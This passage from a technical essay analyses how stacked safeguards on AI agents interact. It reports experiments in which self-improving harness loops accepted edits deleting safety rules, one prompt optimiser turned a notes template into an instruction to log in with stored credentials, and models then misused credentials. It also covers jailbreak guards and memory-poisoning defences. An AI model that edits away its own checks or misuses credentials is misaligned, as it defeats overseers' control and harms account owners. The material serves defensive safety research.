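The four removal losses add up to only 0.8 points, although the full stack prevents 69.2 points of harm. An engineer who saw only the last column might conclude that the rules are useless. The owner label and the credential match have an interaction of 69.2 − 69.2 − 68.4 = −68.4 points, close to the most negative value possible at this harm rate. The figure for the login check is too low, because the audit counts the check itself as misuse when the agent has logged in with the wrong credentials. If the audit didn't count those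 checks as misuse, the login check would also be enough on its own.

### Margin

A stack can lose redundancy without any change in its harm rate, so So and colleagues measure redundancy separately. They call a set of safeguards T protected if its harm rate h(T) is at most 5%. The margin of a protected set is the smallest number of deletions that leaves it unprotected:

m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T, h(T′) > 0.05 }.

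The full AppWorld stack has a margin of 2, because the harm rate exceeds the 5% threshold only after both the owner label and the credential match are removed. The harm rate with the two remaining rules is 5.8%, only just above the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the margin would be 3.

A deletion is masked if the stack is protected both before and after it, and exposing if the stack is protected only before. The researchers classified deletions on one set of tasks and ran the old and new versions of each stack on another set to measure child-only harm, the share of tasks where the new version does harm and the old one does not. Child-only harm was 0.016 for masked deletions and 0.422 for exposing ones.

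A masked deletion can't cause much new harm, because the remaining stack has a harm rate of at most 5%. The probability that a test with k trap tasks detects the deletion is at most 1 − 0.95^k, which is 19% for four tasks. At the measured harm rate of 1.6%, four tasks would detect it about 6% of the time. A larger test would estimate the small increase in harm more precisely, but it wouldn't show the loss of margin, which a tester can see only by removing more safeguards.

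### What self-improving agents delete

Some agents improve their own harness in a loop. A proposer suggests an edit, and an acceptance gate decides whether to keep it by comparing the old and new versions on a batch of tasks. So and colleagues ran 411 such loops under ten gate rules, in AppWorld and in OpsSim, a simulated operations service. In 393 of them, the proposer did nothing but delete a randomly chosen safeguard, so these loops measure which deletions the gates accept, not how often an agent would suggest one. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely. Batches normally held 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

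In AppWorld, the simplest gate kept any edit that increased the number of tasks solved in the batch. It accepted 63% of masked deletions, compared with 36% of edits that changed nothing, so chance explains most of the acceptances. Five of the six loops under this gate ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguard left. None of the six loops under a gate that required a statistically significant improvement ended unprotected. The gates based only on task success accepted 32 deletions that left the stack protected. The batches for those deletions included 114 runs of trap tasks, and none showed child-only harm.

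Another gate also checked every trap task in the batch and rejected edits that caused new harm there. In one loop, it accepted three deletions in a row, leaving only the credential-match rule. With the final harness, DeepSeek misused credentials in 2.5% of runs, below the threshold. Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, misused them in 57.5% of runs with the same harness, compared with none with the original harness and 60% with no safeguards. The remaining rule therefore did almost nothing for Qwen3-30B. Rules that can replace each other with one model may not be able to with another.

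The size of this effect depends on using a weak model. Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, the same harness misused credentials in at most 5% of runs. The result still shows that the deleted rules had some use, even though the gate detected no harm from deleting them.

A harness can also change in ways that counting its safeguards would not reveal. The researchers ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, three times with task success as its only score. It left every credential rule unchanged, but in two of the three optimisations it turned the template for notes into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek still followed the rules and did no harm. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80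 with the original. The misuse occurred on only two tasks with the first harness and three with the second, so these results illustrate the problem but do not reliably estimate how often it occurs.

### Larger batches can delete more

Testers usually respond to a noisy comparison by collecting more data. Under a gate that looks only at task success, more data can make the loss of safeguards worse. If a deletion raises success by g on average, and the difference per task has standard deviation σ, its standardised effect in a batch of n tasks is

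z = g√n / σ.

A significance test accepts the deletion once z is large enough, so a larger batch lets it accept deletions that gain less.

So and colleagues tested this in OpsSim, where the agent clears old cache and lock entries and the trap is a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. One of the four safeguards tells the agent to ask the owner before deleting, and it is the only one that is enough alone for DeepSeek. The researchers made this safeguard lower task success by a controlled amount by leaving the owner silent on some tickets, which the agent then couldn't finish. When task success fell by 15 points, all six harnesses stayed protected in loops with 20-task batches, but all six lost protection with 40-task batches. When it fell by only 3 points, none lost protection with 40-task batches, but five of six did with 120-task batches.

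A simulator had predicted the order before these runs, with break points at losses of 20, 9 and 3 points. The 120-task result is less reliable than the others because its batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances in the 120-task loops.

### Zero losses that have other causes

A removal loss of zero doesn't prove that a safeguard is redundant. One variant of OpsSim had four kinds of trap, each of which only one safeguard could block. Deleting any safeguard from the full stack then caused real harm, at rates of 8% to 34%. Yet the gate that inspected about four trap tasks per batch lost protection in five of six loops. It accepted six deletions, and none of their batches showed new harm, because a small batch rarely contains the one kind of trap that the deleted safeguard blocks.

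More data solves this problem. An audit of 120 harm runs for each version rejected all 23 deletions that the simplest gate had accepted, and every loop kept its full stack. In AppWorld, where the safeguards overlap, the same audit also prevented unprotected harnesses, but five of the six final harnesses had a margin of only 1.

A rule can also look useless because the model already does what the rule requires. In the retail part of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, So and colleagues deleted the instruction to ask for confirmation before changing a record, but DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. The standalone effect and removal loss of such a rule are both near zero, so comparing them would not reveal its value. The rule matters when the operator switches to a model that doesn't ask unprompted.

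### Two ways to keep the margin

One remedy is to freeze the safety text and let the loop edit everything else. In four AppWorld loops with free rewriting, all the final harnesses kept the original rules. They solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks on average, up from 40% for the starting harness, and caused misuse in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In a version of OpsSim with a tight step limit, freezing just the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected, but task success was about 5 points lower than with the unprotected alternative.

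Freezing works only if someone knows which text to freeze. In one final harness, a tip added outside the frozen text discouraged extra account checks.

The other remedy, a margin-aware gate, applies ablation to the harness an edit would produce. It accepts the edit only if that harness stays protected with any one of its safeguards missing. None of six AppWorld loops ended unprotected under this gate, and task success did not fall. Misuse with Qwen3-30B was 3.7%, compared with 21.3% under the gate with the 120-run audit. In OpsSim with the tight step limit, the gate again kept every loop protected. However, it did this by retaining three safeguards that use up steps, which lowered task success by 35 points.

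Under this gate, a small removal loss counts in favor of keeping a safeguard, though an engineer looking for savings might see it as a reason to remove one. If a stack is protected and stays protected after any single removal, its margin is at least 2. The near-zero losses in the AppWorld table are therefore evidence that the stack can survive the failure of one safeguard, but they no longer hold for the remaining safeguards once one is removed. With 30 runs per ablation, 4 of the gate's 22 decisions accepted a harness that should have failed. The gate also tests only whether a rule is present, not how strict it is, and in all three loops with free rewriting it allowed the credential match to become weaker.

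### Predictions that failed

So and colleagues registered 177 predictions and fixed the analysis code in advance. Of the predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims held. Of the other seven, three went in the predicted direction but fell short of the registered threshold, two were stronger than predicted, and in two a gate that checks for harm did worse than predicted.

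In the OpsSim variant without overlap, the researchers expected the inspecting gate to lose no loops, but it lost five. They also predicted that losses would rise steadily with the cost of a safeguard, but the counts were 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 out of six. The margin-aware gate was supposed to leave an average margin of at least 1.5 but left 1.33. The researchers explained the AppWorld acceptances as luck only after an expected gain from deleting safeguards failed to replicate.

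These misses weaken forecasts about which gate will fail and when. They weaken the case for masking much less, because it is based on direct measurements of all 16 subsets. However, the evidence covers only two simulated environments, with one type of harm in each.

### Redundant controls at a small firm

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) found overlapping safeguards in a simulated Hong Kong asset manager. An agent had to email quarterly updates to clients, and 14 of the 415 contact records were for eligible recipients. A manager sent six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people. When the agent's instructions did not state who was eligible, it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs.

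He then added three active controls and a log that doesn't change behaviour. The Purpose control states the authorised task in every turn. The Permission control blocks contact searches outside the authorised group. The Persistence control checks each action just before it happens.

| Active controls | Runs with searches beyond the authorised group | Runs that contacted ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
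| None | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| All three | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Purpose and Persistence | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Persistence only | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Voroshilov describes the result as "redundancy rather than synergy" and concludes that each control is sufficient on its own. The first claim is well supported. Persistence alone prevented all the harm, so removing the other two controls together lost no protection. With all three active, Persistence refused no actions, so those runs would probably have been just as safe without it.

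The evidence that each control is sufficient is weaker, because only Persistence ran alone. When Purpose and Persistence ran together, Persistence again refused nothing, which suggests that Purpose was enough. But a simpler version of Purpose, one sentence in the instructions with no other control, allowed ineligible contact in 4 of 15 runs under the same pressure. Permission ran only alongside both other controls. With 15 runs in each row, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. All the runs with controls used one model. Voroshilov discloses a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

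The table also shows how a tester can detect a masked loss. Removing Permission left the number of harmful runs at zero, but the number of runs with searches beyond the authorised group rose from 0 to 11 out of 15. When Purpose was also removed, the agent tried to email ineligible people 2 to 12 times in each run, and Persistence blocked every attempt. An ablation that counts only completed harm misses both changes. It also misses a drop in usefulness, since runs with Persistence alone took 38 to 51 steps instead of 19 to 25, and two of them reached no recipients.

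### Cut sets and importance measures

Reliability engineers face the same problem in plants with backup equipment. They use a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures (basic events) combine to cause one unwanted outcome (the top event). PTC's software manual page *Fussell-Vesely Importance* defines a cut set as a set of basic events that together cause the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any event from it leaves a set that is no longer a cut set.

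A minimal cut set is a combination of safeguard failures that lets harm through only if all of them occur, and the margin is the number of failures in the smallest such set. With DeepSeek and the 5% threshold, the AppWorld stack has one minimal cut set, which contains the owner label and the credential match. The set excludes the own-account rule, although that rule prevents 52.5 points of harm when used alone. Cut sets treat protection as all or nothing, so they leave out safeguards that only reduce harm.

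Importance measures take probabilities into account. Let Q be the probability of harm, Q(i failed) the probability of harm given that safeguard i has failed, and Q(i works) the probability of harm given that it works. The measures below follow Rausand's textbook slides, *Component Importance*.

Suppose harm occurs if A and B both fail, or if C fails. A and B each fail with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.01, all independently (a weakness shared by A and B would make the risk higher). The minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {C}, and each has a probability of 0.01. The risk is therefore

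Q = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199.

| Measure | Formula | A (and B) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Q(i failed) − Q(i works) | 0.109 − 0.01 = 0.099 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
| Risk achievement worth | Q(i failed) / Q | 0.109 / 0.0199 ≈ 5.5 | 1 / 0.0199 ≈ 50 |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | Probability that a minimal cut set containing i has failed, given harm | 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.50 |

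Some sources calculate Fussell–Vesely importance differently. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), from the research institute of the US power industry, uses the share of risk that would disappear if the safeguard never failed, [Q − Q(i works)] / Q. Here, this gives 0.497 instead of 0.503, and A and C are still equal.

Fussell–Vesely importance helps a team decide what to improve. Halving A's failure probability or halving C's reduces the risk by the same amount, from 0.0199 to 0.01495. If the two improvements cost the same, the team has no reason to prefer one over the other.

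Birnbaum importance is the change in risk per unit change in a safeguard's failure probability. It depends only on the rest of the system, not on the safeguard's own failure probability. Lowering C's failure probability by one percentage point reduces the risk ten times as much as doing so for A. Birnbaum importance also shows where a wrong estimate would matter most, and Rausand suggests using it to decide which components need better data.

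Risk achievement worth is for decisions about doing without a safeguard, either permanently or for an hour of maintenance. With A missing, the risk is 5.5 times as high, and with C missing, harm is certain. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, recommend this measure for deciding which features matter most in reliability assurance and maintenance. They define a separate measure, risk reduction worth, for choosing improvements. It is usually calculated as Q / Q(i works), which is 1.99 for all three safeguards here.

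An ablation supplies the number that risk achievement worth needs, because

removal loss = Q(i failed) − Q, and risk achievement worth = 1 + removal loss / Q.

A removal loss of zero corresponds to a risk achievement worth of 1, as long as Q is above zero. In the AppWorld test, no harm occurred with the full stack in place, so the ratio is undefined and the margin is more useful.

### Why two zeros don't add up to zero

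All three measures in the table describe one change to an otherwise intact system. Removing A costs 8.9 percentage points of risk and removing B costs 8.9, but removing both makes harm certain and costs 98. Once A has gone, B's removal loss rises from 8.9 points to 89.1. In general,

loss from removing A and B = loss from removing A + loss from removing B once A has gone.

Ablating safeguard B alone measures the protection lost while safeguard A is still in place, not the protection lost when A is already gone. Even if removing either safeguard alone causes no loss, removing both can eliminate all of the stack's protection. A team that wants to remove two safeguards therefore needs to test the stack without both.

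*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the US nuclear regulator, lists among the limitations of importance measures that a group of components can be significant for risk even if none of them is significant individually. In some applications, according to the letter, a component counts as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2, or if the first exceeds 0.1 or the second exceeds 100. Suppose A and B had a third duplicate, and each of the system's four safeguards failed with probability 0.01. Each duplicate would then have a Fussell–Vesely importance of about 0.0001 and a risk achievement worth of 1.01, far below every threshold. Removing all three would still make harm certain, about 100 times the current risk.

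One response is to calculate importance for groups, as Haskin, Huang and colleagues (1994) did in *Mean Importance Measures for Groups of Events in Fault Trees*. Another is to decide what must stay by using success paths, the sets of components that prevent the top event if they all work. Top event prevention analysis does this, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reports that some plant operators had stopped using importance measures in favour of it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) applies the method to choosing which equipment to protect against cyberattacks, where adversaries may cause failures that engineers wouldn't expect to occur at random. In the example with A, B and C, the minimal success paths are {A, C} and {B, C}. Removing either A or B leaves one path intact, but removing both breaks every path.

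## Can the choice of metric create or hide synergy?

The calculations so far have mostly measured protection as the percentage-point drop in the attack success rate. A team could also measure the factor by which a safeguard divides that rate, or the number of attempts an attacker needs before one works. Each choice changes what "the sum of the parts" means, so the same results can show synergy on one scale and overlap on another.

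### The same filters on three scales

Suppose every attack on an unprotected system succeeds, and each of two filters misses 10% of attacks, independently of the other. Either filter alone lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 10%, and the two together lower it to 1%.

Each filter divides the attack success rate by ten whether or not the other is running, so the rate is 100% without filters, 10% with one and 1% with both. There is no interaction in ratios. In percentage points, each filter has a standalone effect of 90 and a removal loss of 9, and the interaction is 99 − 90 − 90 = −81 points, which looks like heavy overlap. An attacker who keeps trying needs an average of 1 attempt without filters, 10 with one and 100 with both, so the interaction measured in attempts is 99 − 9 − 9 = +81.

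Independent safeguards can also look synergistic when their effects are measured in percentage points. Suppose an agent's task is safe only if two steps are both safe. Each step is safe with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and each of two safeguards raises a different step's probability to 0.9. The share of safe tasks is 0.25 with no safeguards, 0.45 with one and 0.81 with both. Removing one safeguard from the pair therefore lowers the share by 36 points, nearly twice the 20 points it adds alone. This happens because either step can cause the harm, so securing one helps only if the other is safe.

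Each safeguard multiplies the share of safe tasks by 1.8 with or without the other, so the interaction again vanishes in ratios of safe tasks. But the share of unsafe tasks falls from 75% to 55% with one safeguard and to 19% with both. The first safeguard therefore cuts that share by 27% and the second by 65%, which is synergy in ratios of unsafe tasks. Anyone who reports ratios has to state which share they used. Percentage points avoid this ambiguity, because the safe share rises by as many points as the unsafe share falls.

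### Additive and multiplicative interaction in epidemiology

Epidemiologists face the same choice, though they usually study hazards rather than safeguards. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates it with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.50% with both. The risk with both would be 1.51% if the added risks summed and 5.79% if the relative risks multiplied. The observed risk lies between the two, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative one.

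For two safeguards, let r₀ be the attack success rate with neither, r_A and r_B the rates with one, and r_AB the rate with both. The predictions for r_AB without interaction are

- additive: r_A + r_B − r₀;
- multiplicative: r_A r_B / r₀.

The multiplicative prediction is higher than the additive one by (r₀ − r_A)(r₀ − r_B) / r₀, which is positive whenever both safeguards give some protection alone. No joint rate can match both predictions, so two safeguards that each work alone must interact on at least one of the scales. VanderWeele and Knol draw the same conclusion for exposures and add that finding an interaction on some scale is relatively uninteresting, because it means only that both factors have an effect.

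Two safeguards are synergistic when the attack success rate with both in place is lower than predicted. The additive prediction is lower than the ratio-based one, so synergy measured in percentage points guarantees synergy measured in ratios, but not the reverse. Two hazards are synergistic when their joint risk is higher than predicted, so synergy between them is easier to find on the additive scale. The ratio scale is therefore the more cautious choice for studying dangerous combinations, but not for studying safeguards.

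### Bliss independence and Loewe additivity

Pharmacologists have two standard predictions for the combined effect of two drugs that don't interact. One is Bliss independence, which comes from an example about poisons that *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* retells. Two compounds can each kill an organism, perhaps by damaging different vital systems. If neither affects how the other works, the share of organisms that survive both is the product of the shares that survive each. The multiplicative prediction above is the same calculation for safeguards, with attacks in place of organisms.

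In the earlier invented example, the attack success rate is 60% with neither safeguard, 50% with A alone, 45% with B alone and 10% with both. Safeguard A leaves 50/60, or 83.3%, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and B leaves 45/60, or 75%. If the two acted independently, as the Bliss prediction assumes, together they would leave 0.833 × 0.75 = 62.5% of those attacks, an attack success rate of 37.5%. The pair's 10% rate is 27.5 points below the Bliss prediction and 25 points below the additive one.

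*Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* expresses each drug's effect as a fraction of the untreated control, and dividing by 60 does the same for each safeguard. Multiplying the raw rates would give 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5%, which is too low because it counts the 40% of attacks that fail anyway as stopped by each safeguard. If the measured joint rate had been 30%, the raw calculation would have mislabeled synergy as antagonism, the pharmacologists' word for a combination that does worse than predicted.

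Loewe additivity uses doses. Suppose drug 1 at dose x₁ and drug 2 at dose x₂ together produce some effect, and let X₁ and X₂ be the doses at which each drug would produce that same effect alone. The drugs don't interact if

x₁/X₁ + x₂/X₂ = 1.

The argument for this rule is the sham experiment, in which a researcher unknowingly combines a drug with itself. Suppose a human reviewer stops 10% of attacks with one hour of work a day and 40% with two, because much of the first hour goes on background reading. If the morning and afternoon hours are treated as separate safeguards, Bliss independence predicts that together they stop 1 − 0.9² = 19% of attacks, so the actual 40% would count as synergy even though both hours are the same reviewer's work. Loewe additivity predicts 40%, since each hour is half the dose that stops 40% and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If two different reviewers with this same dose–response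 curve worked an hour each and stopped 30%, they would be synergistic by Bliss and antagonistic by Loewe.

*Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* acknowledges that Bliss fails the sham experiment but argues that nobody splits one drug into two doses in practice. That argument is weaker for AI safeguards, because a team that stacks two guard models built from the same base model is doing something close to that. Even then, the Bliss prediction can be informative. Suppose one copy of a filter lowers attack success from 60% to 50%, and a second, identical copy blocks exactly the same attacks. Attack success stays at 50%, whereas Bliss predicts 41.7%, and the gap correctly shows that the second copy adds no protection.

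Bliss is also more practical here because it requires only the four rates, while Loewe requires a dose–response curve for each safeguard. A team can draw that curve for review time or filter strictness, but not for a permission check that is either on or off.

Researchers disagree about whether a drug's mechanism should determine the choice between the Bliss and Loewe models. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* treats the models as complementary, each defined for particular assumptions about where the drugs act. In *What is synergy?*, Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015) write that little is known about whether those assumptions hold, and they would use both models only to pick out combinations for further study. At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, researchers settled for letting authors choose either model, provided they wrote "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy". According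 to Tang and colleagues, authors could still be tempted to choose the model that predicts the smaller effect, because it makes synergy easier to claim. They propose reserving "strong synergy" for combinations whose effect exceeds both models' predictions.

They also warn against confusing synergy with effectiveness. The two independent filters have an interaction of −81 points and let 1% of attacks through, while safeguards A and B have an interaction of +25 points and let 10% through. A team that chose the pair with the more positive interaction would get the weaker defence.

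### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Only some interactions depend on the scale. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) worked out which ones do in memory experiments. Suppose recall falls more between two tests in one group than in another. The experiment measured only the probability of a correct answer, so the result doesn't by itself show that the first group loses stored information faster. Loftus drew four increasing curves that could link stored information to the probability of a correct answer. Two of them preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

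*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Whether the two increases are equal depends on whether we measure speed or time, and neither scale is wrong.

For two safeguards, Loftus's result gives a simple test. If each safeguard lowers the attack success rate both alone and beside the other, some rescaling that keeps the rates in order will remove the interaction. The rates of 60%, 50%, 45% and 10% pass this test, so rescaling can remove even their large synergy. If these rates are scored 5, 3, 2 and 0, adding A lowers the score by 2 whether B is absent (5 to 3) or present (2 to 0), and adding B lowers it by 3 whether A is absent (5 to 2) or present (3 to 0).

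Changing the scale cannot remove an interaction if neither safeguard has any effect alone, as long as the new scale keeps the results in the same order. If the rate is 60% with no safeguards, 60% with either one alone and 10% with both, the first three systems get the same score on any such scale, so each standalone effect is zero and each removal loss is nonzero. Rescaling also cannot remove a reversal, where a safeguard helps in one setting and harms in another. In the *AgentSys* experiment, the sanitizer lowered task completion without the validator and raised it with the validator. If both differences are real, that interaction exists on every scale that preserves the order of the results.

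Wagenmakers and colleagues call the case where a safeguard has no effect on its own "borderline nonremovable", because it depends on an exact equality that no finite experiment can establish. Two rates can differ even when the measured difference is not statistically significant. If the true rates were 60%, 59%, 59% and 10%, the interaction would be removable.

But the rescaling would have to treat a fall from 60% to 59% as equal to a fall from 59% to 10%, which few operators could defend. So an interaction that rescaling can remove may still be real. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) points out that researchers who accepted only reversals as evidence would overlook important interactions, and that it matters more for a scale to be interpretable than additive. The scores of 5, 3, 2 and 0 are additive, but they don't measure anything an operator wants to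 prevent.

Loftus's objection also has less force when people care about the measured rate itself. Psychologists record recall to learn about memory, but an operator who records attack success may simply want fewer successful attacks, and then needs no theory of a hidden quantity behind the rate. The objection applies fully again when a report claims that two safeguards "reinforce each other" as mechanisms.

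### Floors and ceilings

An attack success rate can't fall below zero, and this alone can produce a negative interaction. If each of two safeguards prevents more than half of the successful attacks, their standalone effects add up to more than 100% of those attacks. For the two filters that each miss 10%, adding the effects predicts an attack success rate of 10 + 10 − 100 = −80%. *Testing Interactions in Multinomial Processing Tree Models* points out that measuring strong effects on probabilities as differences artificially implies an interaction, and that measuring them as ratios avoids the problem.

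Some real tests come close to the floor of 0% attack success. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares seven safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model produce content it should refuse. Under an automated attack, a guard classifier reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. A safeguard called the perturbation aggregator reduced it to 65%, and the other five had no clear effect. Once the guard is in place, no other safeguard can lower the rate by more than 3 points. If the aggregator worked independently of the guard, it would still stop 12% of the attacks that reached it, but this would lower the rate only from 3.0% to about 2.6%, a contribution of 0.4 points instead of 9.

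Ratios remove this distortion in principle, but there may be too little data to use them. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 3.0% from 2.6% at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 32,000 independent attempts on each version. The same study also ran the attack on a model with stronger built-in safety training, where it succeeded too rarely to estimate precisely how much the safeguards' failures overlap. With so few successes to prevent, even standalone effects have to be small, and a result of "no synergy" would be weak evidence that synergy is absent.

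At the ceiling, the distortion can be in the opposite direction. Many tests give an attacker several attempts and count a success if any of them works. For example, an attacker might get 100 attempts against the earlier two filters, which each miss 10%, with misses occurring at random on every attempt.

| | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% |
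| One filter | 10% | 99.997% |
| Both filters | 1% | 63.4% |
| Interaction | −81 points | +36.6 points |

The filters haven't changed, but allowing more attempts has changed the result from strong overlap to strong synergy. With 100 attempts, a tester would almost certainly record 100% for each filter alone, which would suggest the pattern that no rescaling can remove. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against this inference because tests near a ceiling have very little power to detect small differences. A tester could in theory convert the 100-attempt rates back to single-attempt rates and recover the tenfold reduction, but would have to distinguish 99.997% from 100%.

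### Scores that mix safety with usefulness

A safeguard that blocks attacks may also block legitimate work, so some benchmarks combine safety and usefulness in one score. Such a score can show synergy merely because the safeguards block some of the same legitimate tasks. For example, the score might be the average of safety (100 minus the attack success rate) and usefulness (the percentage of legitimate tasks completed).

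| Safeguards in place | Safety | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| A only, or B only | 55 | 70 | 62.5 |
| A and B | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Protection is additive, with each safeguard contributing 15 points whether or not the other is present. Either safeguard alone reduces usefulness by 20 points, and both together still reduce it by only 20 because they turn away the same legitimate requests. The score falls by 2.5 with either safeguard alone and rises by 5 with both, an interaction of +10. An engineer who saw only the score would wrongly conclude that A and B protect the system only when used together. Rescaling the score would not correct this mistake, because each safeguard lowers the score when added alone but raises it when added to the other.

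Averaging protection and usefulness into one score can also hide synergy. If the pair with attack success rates of 60%, 50%, 45% and 10% has a usefulness of 90 with neither safeguard or just one, and 65 with both, the average scores are 65, 70, 72.5 and 77.5, and the interaction is zero. Together, the safeguards add 25 points more protection than the sum of their separate gains, but this is cancelled by a 25-point loss in usefulness. Anyone deciding whether to install the pair needs to know about both effects.

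*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) shows that the usefulness half can be hard to interpret even by itself. It tested four defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and later retrieves as fact. A sanitizer blocks conversation turns that contain known attack phrases, and a provenance check blocks turns that didn't come from the user. An anomaly detector uses a language model to check whether each turn looks suspicious before the agent stores anything from it. A reranker uses the model to check whether each retrieved memory should be trusted. Bhowmik ran each defence alone and all four together on five long, attack-free conversations, three times per condition, and compared the answers to 255 questions with those of an undefended agent.

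| Defence | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Provenance check | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Anomaly detector | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Reranker | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

The token costs add up exactly (tokens are the units of text that a language model processes). The accuracy figures don't, but Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit. The anomaly detector blocked one harmless turn in each of three conversations, which changed the memories the agent later extracted. Rebuilding the memories can shift accuracy by more than 4.7 points even when no defence acts. In one conversation, accuracy rose by 9.1 points with the provenance check, which couldn't block anything because the dataset doesn't record where turns come from. The 95% interval for the full stack runs from +0.1 to +9.4 points, and two other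 significance tests found no clear effect.

In a combined score, those 4.7 points would have counted in the stack's favour. The score would also have left out a harm that accuracy doesn't measure. The reranker alone withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 of its deletions found only two justified. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, but only three of these turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In the full stack, the share of questions affected was 8.0%. Bhowmik doesn't treat the difference as an interaction, in which the other defences restrain the reranker, because the reranker was given a different set of memories in the full stack.

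Comparing against the wrong baseline can also create an apparent loss in performance. An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the reranker, but 2.9 of those points came from answering the questions with a different model than the baseline used. No condition included an attack, so the experiment can't show whether the four defences protect better together. It measures only how much they reduce performance.

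### Choosing a scale for the decision

Percentage points are the natural scale when each successful attack does about the same damage. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month at false refunds, and a company can install one or both of two filters that each miss 10% of attempts. False refunds fall from 1,000 to 100 with one filter and to 10 with both. If running a filter for a month costs as much as 200 refunds, the company should install only one, because the second would prevent just 90 refunds even though it also divides fraud by ten.

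VanderWeele and Knol make the same case with a drug in short supply. It raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The relative increase is larger in the first group (2.5 times against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* likewise describes the additive scale as more relevant to disease prevention, because it helps decide who should receive an intervention.

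Choosing the right scale doesn't by itself settle whether there is synergy. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study that asked whether people exposed to asbestos need special help to stop smoking. The additive scale fits this question because the relevant quantity is the number of cancers that quitting would prevent. People with both exposures had 43.1 times the risk of people with neither, compared with an additive prediction of 30.9 times. The difference was not statistically significant, and Berrington de González and Cox read this as a sign that a special programme is unnecessary. But the 95% interval for the joint relative risk ran from 20.1 to 88.6, so the data are also consistent with a large excess over the additive prediction.

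If one success does all the damage, as with the theft of a signing key, the chance of at least one success matters more than the number of successes. An operator who expects 100 attempts should therefore use the 100-attempt column of the table above. At that number of attempts, one filter alone gives almost no protection, so the synergy between the two is real for this decision. The metric's ceiling accurately describes the operator's situation, though it would mislead a researcher studying how the filters work.

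Attacker cost is the better scale when attackers give up once an attack stops being profitable. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and a stolen account sells for $200. If getting an account costs an attacker $50 on average with one filter and $500 with both, attacks stay profitable until the second filter is added. This scale requires an estimate of what attackers can earn, and it doesn't work for attackers who don't care about money.

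A claim about how safeguards interact needs a prediction of what they would do if they worked independently. For filters in sequence, this is usually the Bliss product. Even a clear departure from that prediction doesn't show what caused it. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* cautions that neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological mechanism, and the same limit applies to safeguards.

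Researchers who can't justify one scale can report several. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for drug responses between 0 and 1, with a second scale as a check when the choice is uncertain. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For the pair with rates of 60%, 50%, 45% and 10%, adding effects in log-odds predicts a joint rate of 35.3%, close to the additive 35% and the Bliss 37.5%. All three predictions are well above the measured 10%, so the pair shows synergy on each scale. But log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and safeguard tests often produce those values. Publishing all four rates, with safety and usefulness in separate columns, lets readers calculate the interaction on the scale that suits their decision.

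## What exactly is removed when a safeguard is switched off?

A removal loss compares a full stack with the same stack minus one safeguard, but "minus one safeguard" can mean several things. Many safeguards receive only the inputs that an earlier one sends them, and a separate rule determines what happens to inputs they leave undecided. Switching a safeguard off can change both which inputs the other safeguards receive and how undecided inputs are handled, and these changes may account for most of the measured loss.

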